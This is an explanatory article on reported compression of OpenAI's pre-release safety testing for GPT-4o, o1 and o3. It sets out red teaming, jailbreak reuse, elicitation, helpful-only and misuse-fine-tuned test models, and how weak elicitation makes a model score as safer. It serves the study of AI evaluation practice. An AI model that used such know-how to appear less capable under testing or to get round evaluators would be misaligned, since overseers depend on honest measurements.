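# Reported compression of pre-release safety testing at OpenAI, 2024–2025

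## How OpenAI tests a model before release

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported (in an article also carried by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had days to evaluate newer OpenAI models, including o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

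OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, builds its products on large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text, and lately from images and sound, and then respond to what a user types or says. The same model can draft a letter, repair software or explain a laboratory procedure, so nobody can list in advance everything it will be able to do. OpenAI therefore tests each major model before releasing it to the public, to find out what it could help a malicious person do and whether its safeguards hold. Both newspapers focused mainly on tests for the gravest harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

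### From early checkpoint to launch

Engineers first train a model on a large amount of data, then adjust it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Along the way they save versions of the model, called checkpoints, and testing can run from the first usable checkpoint until launch. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, that most of the effective testing comes after the first stage of training, because filtering the data cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

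The tests that need the least human labour are automated question sets. Engineers send the checkpoint a fixed list of prompts, and an autograder, which is another model, marks the answers against a rule, such as whether the reply breaks OpenAI's content policy. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results from several such sets, including one that covers requests for hateful content, illicit advice and similar material. In that set's category for extremist propaganda, o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, scored 0.93, or 28 correct refusals out of 30 prompts. Engineers can repeat these sets on every new checkpoint, but the sets cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

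In red teaming, people look for problems by deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Ten people tested early checkpoints, with one question and answer per conversation. Thirty tested versions with the first safeguards, then 65 tested later checkpoints and release candidates, and 65 tested the final candidates in the iPhone app. The work continued past the May launch because OpenAI released the text version first and held back the voice features. OpenAI also uses red teaming to build its automated tests. It turned the GPT-4o red teamers' findings into quantitative tests, and for o3 it reused jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) from earlier red teaming.

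Some tests need human subjects. To measure whether GPT-4o could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about each stage of the process. It randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only version that it had trained to answer risky biology questions without refusing. To measure how persuasive the model's voice was, it surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, then surveyed opinions again a week later to see whether any change had lasted. A study with a one-week follow-up cannot be finished within a week, however many people work on it. This does not contradict the Post's account, since the voice features were not part of the May launch.

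Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training. Testers need it because a single refusal to answer a dangerous question reveals little about what the model knows. For the hacking tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the model standard security software, up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt and ten attempts at each of 172 puzzles from hacking competitions. The model solved 19 per cent of the high-school puzzles, none of the collegiate ones and 1 per cent of the professional ones. A stronger method uses a helpful-only model, which OpenAI defines in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) as one that answers any request, including harmful ones. Engineers have to produce that version through extra training before testing can begin. Hurried testers can cut back on elicitation without leaving a visible gap in the results,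 because a poorly elicited model scores as safer.

OpenAI also uses outside testers. Some laboratories run their own tests, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual specialists try realistic tasks with the model and score its help. For o3 and o4-mini, the outside testers included METR, a research non-profit that studies what AI systems can do without human help; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; Pattern Labs, which tested hacking skills; and the US and UK governments' AI institutes. OpenAI gave its third-party assessors early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. It has them sign non-disclosure agreements and reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before they appear. Outside testing sometimes happens after release. METR and Apollo Research did the work described in the GPT-4o system card after OpenAI had released the text version.

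The results of the catastrophic-risk tests go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by OpenAI's leaders. The group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to launch, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. Leaders may also decide without the group. The group's review has to fit between the last test and the launch.

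### The rules OpenAI wrote for itself

OpenAI tests for catastrophic risk under a set of company rules, first published as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. It covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human direction. OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. The framework's limits on release and development applied in every category.

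| Level | What the model can do for someone making a weapon | What OpenAI could do with a model at this level after adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as much as a textbook or a search engine | Release it |
| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Release it |
| High | Give such help to anyone with basic training, or enable an expert to develop a new threat | Develop it further, but not release it |
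| Critical | Enable anyone to make a known threat, or an expert to make a highly dangerous new one | Neither release it nor develop it further |

The ratings in the right-hand column are those after "mitigations", OpenAI's word for safeguards such as training a model to refuse. OpenAI committed to testing twice. Testers would first measure the worst case they knew of, including versions with extra training for a particular misuse and no safeguards, and would then repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above Medium in the second round. The highest category rating sets the overall rating. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium overall because the Safety Advisory Group had found it borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described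 the Medium limit as its current rule.

OpenAI was much less specific about timing. It promised to run the tests "as often as needed", before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. It set no minimum number of days, so even a one-week test could satisfy the framework, provided the scores came out at Medium or below. Anyone who faults OpenAI under its own rules for a short test therefore has to argue that haste made the scores unreliable.

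OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work, and kept High and Critical as thresholds. Before release, a model that reaches High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The tracked categories are now biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above Low. It also added a provision on what it may do if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

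OpenAI now divides its tests into two types, a change that matters for the speed of testing. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning scores set in advance. "Deep dives", such as expert red teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations, check the automated results, and the Safety Advisory Group can call for one when it wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay under the warning level, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and ask for nothing further. OpenAI said it made the change because it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

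The timing complicates any judgement of o3. The Financial Times report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, appeared on 11 April, the date on Investing.com's summary of it, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI published its second framework four days later, and o3 was its first launch under that framework. So the testers who spoke to the newspaper were describing work they had done before the new rules came out.

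### What OpenAI promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would carry out internal and external security testing of their AI systems "before their release", partly by independent experts. In the commitments themselves, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to build a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. The testing was to give significant attention to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication and harms to society such as discrimination. OpenAI posted the same list on its site as *Moving AI governance forward*.

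The promise set no testing period, and the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that it also named no common tests or benchmarks. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. OpenAI did not argue that GPT-4o fell outside that scope, although by the company's own account the model only matched the existing GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI described its safety reporting as consistent with the commitments, and a spokesperson told the Post that the company had conducted extensive internal and external tests to comply with them.

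The commitments were voluntary. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. They include no penalty for a company that tests too little.

### What "testing time" can mean

With no required period in either document, a figure such as "one week" or "six months" means only what the speaker chose to count. People who talk about testing time may have any of four periods in mind:

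- The testing programme is all the safety work on a model, from the first tests of early versions to release.
- The access window is the number of days on which an outside tester could use the model before its release.
- The days actually worked are those on which testers ran tests or studied the results. They can be far fewer than the days of access.
- The final-model window runs from the day the version meant for release is ready to the day it goes out.

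An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose red teamers get the first checkpoint of a model on day 1, and engineers run automated question sets on each new checkpoint from then on. On day 50 an outside laboratory receives a nearly finished checkpoint. It keeps its access until release, but its staff have other commitments and work on the model on only eight days. The version meant for release is ready on the morning of day 64. The company's own team runs the full set of catastrophic-risk tests on days 64 to 68, an advisory group reviews the results on day 69, and the company releases the model on the evening of day 70.

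| Period | Days in the example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Testing programme | 1 to 70 | Ten weeks |
| Access window | 50 to 70 | Three weeks |
| Days actually worked by the outside laboratory | Eight days between 50 and 70 | Eight days |
| Final-model window | 64 to 70 | One week |

An employee who ran the last tests and a company spokesperson can both be truthful when the employee says the company tested the model in one week and the spokesperson says ten.

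The value of the first nine weeks of testing depends on how much the model changed afterwards. The early results probably still hold if engineers only polished the model, but they describe a weaker model if further training added new abilities. This was already in dispute in the Financial Times report, where a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released.

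Mixing up the periods distorts comparisons over time even more. Suppose the company in the example had also tested its previous model for ten weeks, including one week at the end. A reporter who compares the old model's ten weeks with the new model's last week will find a 90% cut where nothing has changed. Comparing only total testing time can hide a real cut, since a company could keep its ten-week programme while shortening the final-model window from three weeks to one. The reported drop from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3 is a reduction of that size only if both figures refer to the same kind of period.

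## What insiders said about GPT-4o in 2024

The one-week figure for GPT-4o describes the end of its testing programme, when OpenAI ran catastrophic-risk tests on the version it meant to release. Outside red teamers had been testing earlier versions since March. The Washington Post published the figure two months after the launch and no later than 12 July 2024, when the Washington Examiner summarised the report in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* (2024). OpenAI did not publish the model's system card until 8 August, so the Post's readers had only the accounts of insiders and the company.

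### The weeks before the launch

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, so the team was also using a largely untried procedure.

In April, a member of the preparedness team, which runs the catastrophic-risk tests, realised that time would be tight. He raised this with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and they agreed on what he called a "fallback plan". If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

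A few weeks before the launch date, the team began dry runs so that it could start work as soon as the final model arrived. It scheduled human evaluators in different cities to be on standby, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices before testing of GPT-4o had begun. One of the Post's sources complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers then ran the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May.

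The rehearsals make the week less alarming, because testers can recruit evaluators, write questions and check their software before they have the final model. Work that depends on the final model's answers, such as looking into a surprising score or trying a better prompt after a failed attempt, has to wait. A team that has prepared well can run all its planned tests in a week and still have little time to follow up on what it finds.

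Many of the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests. According to the Post, they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. They objected to the precedent, so GPT-4o's later record, good or bad, does not settle whether they were right. Employees could reasonably fear that if OpenAI rushed the tests for a model it thought harmless, it would do the same with a more dangerous one.

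### Who spoke, and what OpenAI conceded

Three people familiar with the matter gave the Post the critical account. They asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and the newspaper did not describe their jobs. The preparedness team's representative, who also spoke anonymously, described the fallback plan, the dry runs and the warning to the Safety Advisory Group.

The representative's account is the most useful of the four because he was defending the tests and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how rushed they were, as a critic with a grievance might. He said that a week had been enough to complete them, that the team had not skimped, and that it had the full support of top executives. But he accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. He said the team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself not to do it that way again.

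OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and that it had committed to allowing more time for the process in future. In the remarks the Post printed, Held did not dispute the single week of testing or the early party invitations.

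The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni in just one week* treats the delay to the voice function, by then due in the autumn, as a further sign of haste, because many users had expected it at launch. The delay also supports Held, since it shows that OpenAI could postpone part of a product when the safety work was unfinished. But OpenAI postponed the voice features, whereas the employees were complaining about the tests of the model it released in May.

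Neither The Decoder nor the Washington Examiner had its own source on the tests, so their articles do not corroborate the Post's. Outsiders had no other way to check. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that there were no meaningful assurances that companies faithfully followed their internal policies. The White House, which had obtained OpenAI's testing promise a year earlier, told the Post only that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments.

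### What Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo add

Three former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names in 2024. People often cite their criticism alongside the Post's story, but none of them described the week of testing.

Jan Leike, the insider closest to the events, resigned days after the launch. On 17 May, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his explanation. He wrote that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. He was still at the company when the preparedness team ran its tests, so he may have known how they went. But he co-led a different team, Superalignment, which OpenAI had set up to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. His complaint was about the company's priorities over several years, and he didn't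 mention GPT-4o or any particular test.

William Saunders, a research engineer, worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which later became Superalignment, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (2024). In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, he said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. This closely matches what the Post's sources described, but Saunders resigned in February 2024, before the April talks about the fallback plan. His remark is therefore evidence that hurried safety work at OpenAI began before GPT-4o.

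Saunders repeated the charge before a Senate subcommittee in September, saying that OpenAI had pioneered aspects of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He saw a real risk that the company would miss important dangers in future systems, and he said the whole industry had an incentive to put speed first. He gave no example of a rushed test and did not mention the GPT-4o week. His testimony partly helps explain Leike's complaint, because he said that Superalignment's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. That complaint is about resources for long-term research, which is a separate issue from how much time OpenAI allowed for testing a product.

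Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, had also left in April, before the tests. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 people remained of some 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. He said people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable AI systems. Kokotajlo's count covers people who mostly studied how to control future AI, so it does not show that the preparedness team was short of testers in May.

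Confidentiality agreements help explain why the named critics spoke in general terms and the people with details stayed anonymous. In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter complaining that broad agreements like these blocked them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. As a result, the only named person to address the most specific claims about the test week is OpenAI's spokesperson, in reply.

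### Nine days, and a conference at Google

The Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the date, but it did not say why. The version of the article that the Sun Journal carried does not give Google's plans as a reason.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported in Fortune on 1 October 2024 that Google's plans had largely determined the deadline for GPT-4o. According to their sources, OpenAI knew that Google would announce new AI features, and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's, at its I/O developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from the conference, so it scheduled a live event for 13 May.

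The Wall Street Journal had published parts of the same timeline a few days earlier, on 27 September. According to Slashdot's short digest of the Journal's article, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Kahn and colleagues wrote that several sources had independently confirmed the Journal's reporting to them, but did not specify which parts.

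One source said that teams had only nine days to assess GPT-4o's safety and worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the launch date. That is at least 180 hours, or more than a month of ordinary working time. The long hours partly made up for the short schedule, but exhausted people make more mistakes.

The small difference between Fortune's nine days and the Post's single week may come from what each source was counting. The Post's sources were talking about the tests under the Preparedness Framework, while Fortune's source spoke of safety assessments in general. The nine days could also include time for setting up tests and reporting results. If they ended on the eve of the launch, they began on Saturday 4 May. Both figures fit a period of little more than a week for testing the final model. OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had run Preparedness tests throughout training and development,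 "including a final sweep before model launch", which is compatible with both figures.

Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time, the same source said. She had sometimes delayed earlier releases at their request, over commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the date could not change. This fits well with the April plan, because leaders who expected to be able to move the launch would have had less need to keep an older version in reserve.

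An OpenAI spokesperson denied this description and told Fortune that only the company's internal safety and readiness processes determined when it released models. That is hard to reconcile with what the preparedness representative had told the Post in July. He said the team knew in April that it would be short of time, planned its rehearsals around a launch date and told its reviewers to expect a rush. The team would have had no reason to rush the tests if the launch date had depended on them.

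The evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of Google is weaker than the evidence that the date was fixed. It depends on anonymous sources and on the closeness of the two events. Fortune (2024) called OpenAI's launch "preemptive" on 15 May, long before insiders explained the timing. The motive is plausible, since companies often schedule announcements to upstage one another. But OpenAI may have planned to release the product that month anyway and picked 13 May to upstage Google's conference, in which case the conference would not explain the whole rush. No published account gives the date that OpenAI would otherwise have chosen.

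### The dispute over persuasion

Unlike the Post, Kahn and colleagues reported a source's claim that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing when it launched GPT-4o, and had released the model based on a preliminary finding that it was safe. A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's own limit for persuasion, the model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something, and told colleagues that the rating might really be High.

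OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Medium. Under the rules at the time, a High rating would have barred its release unless safeguards lowered the rating to Medium.

According to the system card, OpenAI reached that rating by measuring how far articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o shifted people's opinions on selected political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three cases out of twelve. The text version of GPT-4o had just crossed from Low into Medium under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance.

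OpenAI rejected the researcher's conclusion. A spokesperson said it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that the Medium rating was correct. The spokesperson attributed the higher ratings found after the launch to a methodological flaw in the later tests, and said hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

In this reply, OpenAI concedes that later tests produced higher ratings, so the disagreement is about which tests to believe. OpenAI could well be right. Results depend heavily on the topics, the participants and the quality of the human articles, so a badly designed repeat could easily produce a false High. The pre-launch test has the same weakness. A method that rates a model at the bottom edge of Medium once and High another time needs careful checking before anyone relies on either score. The statement Fortune quoted did not describe the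 flaw, so outsiders cannot judge it.

A record of safe use is poor evidence on this point. People seldom notice when a well-written text has changed their mind, so they would not report it as a harm. The framework also covered the worst a model could do if someone tried to misuse it, and ordinary use by millions of people reveals little about that.

Even if OpenAI is right that the later tests were flawed, the hurried schedule was still a problem because the company was arguing about the rating after the launch, when its rule against releasing a model rated High could no longer prevent the release. More time with the final model would have given testers a chance to repeat the study, find the flaw and settle the rating before launch.

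OpenAI stopped running this kind of test when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on terms of service that restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations.

### Where the two sides agree

| Claim | Who made it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| The final Preparedness tests took one week | The Post's sources | Its preparedness representative confirmed it |
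| Staff received party invitations before the tests began | The Post's sources | No reply in the article |
| The launch date stayed fixed while testers asked for more time | A source of Kahn and colleagues | It says that safety and readiness alone decide release dates |
| Google's conference largely decided the date | Sources of Kahn and colleagues | Denied |
| Testing was not fully finished or verified at launch | One source of Kahn and colleagues | Its representative said that a week was enough to complete the tests |
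| Later tests gave a higher persuasion rating | One source of Kahn and colleagues | It accepts this, and blames a flaw in the tests |
| An earlier, tested version stood ready as a fallback | OpenAI's representative | This is its own claim |

The length of the final tests is the best-supported claim in the table, since a critic and a defender of the process gave the same figure. The representative and Fortune's source could both be describing the same week accurately, because a team can complete every test on its list without verifying the results, particularly when the reviewers have been told to expect little time.

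The number of separate witnesses is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues interviewed current and former employees and other people familiar with the company. Some of them may also have been the Post's sources, so the articles may not be fully independent accounts.

### What the fallback plan could and could not do

The fallback plan is OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it put the launch ahead of safety. Leaders who have announced an event or invited staff to a party are under pressure to explain away a bad test result. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could have acted on such a result and still had a model to present on 13 May. The plan also somewhat weakens the party invitations as evidence for the charge, because OpenAI could expect to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found.

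The plan to keep an older version in reserve did much less about the danger that worried the testers. A reserve version helps only if someone finds a problem with the new one in time, and hurried testing makes that less likely. In the persuasion dispute, if the High reading had come in on 10 May, OpenAI could have launched the older version, looked for a flaw in the test and switched to the newer model a few weeks later. The reading came after the launch, so the plan didn't help.

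An earlier version is not always the safer choice either, because it may have fewer dangerous abilities but also less safety training. In OpenAI's tests of the voice features, an early GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 83 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the released version. These tests did not measure catastrophic risk, and OpenAI has not said whether that early model was the one in reserve, but the results show how much a model's behaviour can change in the last stages of development.

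If OpenAI had an earlier version that had already been through the tests, it could have launched that version on 13 May and spent another month testing the final one. The representative did not address this option in the Post. Presumably the newer version was better, and the company had an understandable commercial reason to present its best model the day before Google's conference.

OpenAI has not published the details needed to judge how much weight the plan deserves. The representative did not define "anything alarming" or say who would have made the decision. The Preparedness section of the system card gives one rating per category and no separate results for an earlier version. If the reserve model was similar to the final one, its tests would be good evidence about both, and the single week would matter less.

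### The promise of more time

The first major test of Held's commitment to allow more time came on 12 September 2024, two months after she made it, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The stakes were higher than with GPT-4o. Saunders told the Senate five days later that o1 was the first system to show steps towards a biological-weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

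According to Kahn and colleagues, some employees thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. Many teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but a source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to release it almost as soon as training had ended. OpenAI normally finishes adjusting a model's answers to make them more helpful and safer before release, but the team responsible was still working on o1 when the article appeared, nearly three weeks after the model's release.

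The source said Altman's motive this time was to convince potential investors that OpenAI still led the field. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. OpenAI replied through two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations at every step of the model's development and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

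The o1 account is weaker evidence of short testing than the GPT-4o account. Much of it concerns whether the product was good enough, most of it rests on a single source, and nobody said how many days the safety tests lasted. It shows that some employees were still complaining of rushed releases after OpenAI had said it would allow more time, but not whether the company kept Held's promise.

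## What testers said about the reasoning models in 2025

After o1, OpenAI released more reasoning models, including o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Like o1, they work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and this training also makes them better at trying different strategies and catching their own mistakes.

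These models were far stronger than GPT-4o in some of the areas OpenAI tests for catastrophic risk. By OpenAI's figures, o3 solved 59 per cent of professional-level hacking puzzles, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o, although o3 had 12 attempts at each puzzle and GPT-4o had ten. OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A hurried test could therefore miss more dangerous capabilities than it could have in 2024.

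### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. The claims and quotations here come from other outlets' accounts of that report, which agree on the main figures but differ on some details.

The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or third-party testers, according to a ZDNET article that JikGuard reposted as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said they had "just days" to evaluate new models, instead of the usual several months. They also said the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks testers found.

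Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3. One person testing the model at the time told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important", and called the haste reckless. The sources blamed the haste on OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals.

For comparison, sources said that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, released in 2023, and that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. The person who described that discovery also accused OpenAI of "not prioritising public safety at all", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

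The two-month delay is the most important detail, because a tester who had stopped after a week would have reported GPT-4 as safer than it was. The accounts do not name the abilities or explain why testers took so long to find them. Testers will probably need months with each new model too if the abilities were hard to draw out of GPT-4, but if nobody had thought of the right test until then, the next team can run that test in its first week.

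OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also answered two technical complaints about what the testers tested, which would matter even if they had had plenty of time.

### Which version the testers had

The first complaint came from the former technical employee who objected to testing checkpoints. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, an argument it had already made about o1. According to the *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI ran the catastrophic-risk tests and outside red teaming on a near-final checkpoint, and the tests for refusals and similar behaviour on the version it released on 5 December. Between the two, it improved how well the model followed instructions and requested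 formats. Because the base model had not changed, OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied.

That argument is reasonable for tests of knowledge, since teaching a model to format its answers better does not teach it biology. It is weaker for tests in which the model has to use software and complete a task in many steps, because a model that misreads its instructions will fail whatever it knows. In the o3 card, OpenAI suspected that o3-mini had done badly on a programming test because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about the tool format. OpenAI also credited o3's better hacking scores partly to improved tool use. The gap between o3-mini and o3 is probably much larger than the gap between two checkpoints of o1, but instruction following was among the skills OpenAI improved after testing o1.

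Months before the Financial Times story, outsiders had complained about which model versions OpenAI tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the tests in the card were largely not run on o1. He also found the scores on many of the Preparedness tests so unreasonably low that he would not take them seriously even for a weaker checkpoint. Testing the final version would have dealt with his first objection, but not his objection to how well OpenAI had elicited the model's abilities.

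METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends putting more emphasis on testing during development than on adding tests before release, because a powerful model can pose risks while a company is still developing it or using it internally. A company that tests only the final version learns about dangerous abilities late. The former employee's criticism is fair if OpenAI tests checkpoints instead of the final model, but much less so if it tests both.

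OpenAI tested both earlier checkpoints of o3 and its launch candidates, the versions it meant to release, at least to some extent. The system card, dated 16 April, describes automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by a final automated sweep of the launch candidates. Outside assessors also had access to the launch candidates, but METR did the work described in the card on earlier checkpoints, over 15 days. The people who looked for weaknesses in o3's handling of images used several near-final checkpoints, and OpenAI pooled their results.

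The card addresses the complaint for automated tests, but it does not show that people spent much time with the final version. If the last round of adjustments introduced a weakness that the automated tests did not cover, the earlier human testing could not have found it.

The final sweep also could not fully measure the model's abilities. On OpenAI's long-form questions about making biological weapons, the launch candidates refused every question about operational planning, so OpenAI needed a different version to measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

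### Removing refusals and training for misuse

Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training on a chosen set of examples. The misuse tests that OpenAI promised in its 2023 framework depended on it, because it may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. OpenAI also meant to use the scores of models without safeguards to help decide how tightly to guard them against theft.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the o3-mini safety report mentioned only a fine-tuned GPT-4o that could solve a particular biological task, and gave no fine-tuning results for newer models. This testing is expensive because it requires special datasets, outside experts and additional training.

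Critics asked whether OpenAI had fine-tuned its newest models to test for misuse at all. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The lack of a standard explains why companies might fine-tune in different ways, but it doesn't answer the critics' question.

Five days later, the o3 card described tests on helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini. The critics wanted tests on a different kind of model. Engineers make both kinds through extra training, but for different purposes.

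| Version | What engineers do | What a test of it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Launch candidate | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | What an ordinary user can get from it |
| Helpful-only model | Train it to answer every request | What it can already do once its refusals are gone |
| Model fine-tuned for misuse | Train it on dangerous tasks to make it better at them | How far someone with skill and money could push it |

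A helpful-only model will answer any question, and a model fine-tuned for misuse has also been trained in a dangerous skill, such as making weapons. The Financial Times story concerned tests on fine-tuned models, so results from helpful-only models do not confirm or refute it.

These results were still useful because o3 would have looked safer than it was if OpenAI had tested only the launch candidates. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20 per cent at every stage of the biological-weapons questions that the launch candidates had partly refused. On another test, which asked models to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, only a helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had adapted the questions from a published set, so online discussion may have helped the models.

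OpenAI also did better than is usual in the industry at reporting results for models both with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies rarely test both versions and that results from only one can mislead. The o3 card gives results for both on several tests. OpenAI later wrote that outside organisations testing for cyber and biological risks had also used both versions.

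OpenAI conceded in the o3 system card that its test results were only a "lower bound" on what the models could do, and that more prompting or fine-tuning might draw out more. Any added capability matters most when a model is close to a risk threshold, because it could change the model's rating. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold for biology, but the company warned that its models were about to cross it.

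#### What Adler and Kokotajlo said

Steven Adler made the most detailed criticism. He had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left the company (Frazier and Adler, 2025, *Scaling Laws*). He praised OpenAI for setting "such a high bar" by committing to test customised versions of its models, but said that if it was not keeping that commitment, "the public deserves to know" (Outsource Accelerator, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*).

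He made the case at more length in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that only OpenAI had promised to test versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. He argued that without these tests companies underestimate the risks of their models, but suggested that those unwilling to go that far could make smaller improvements.

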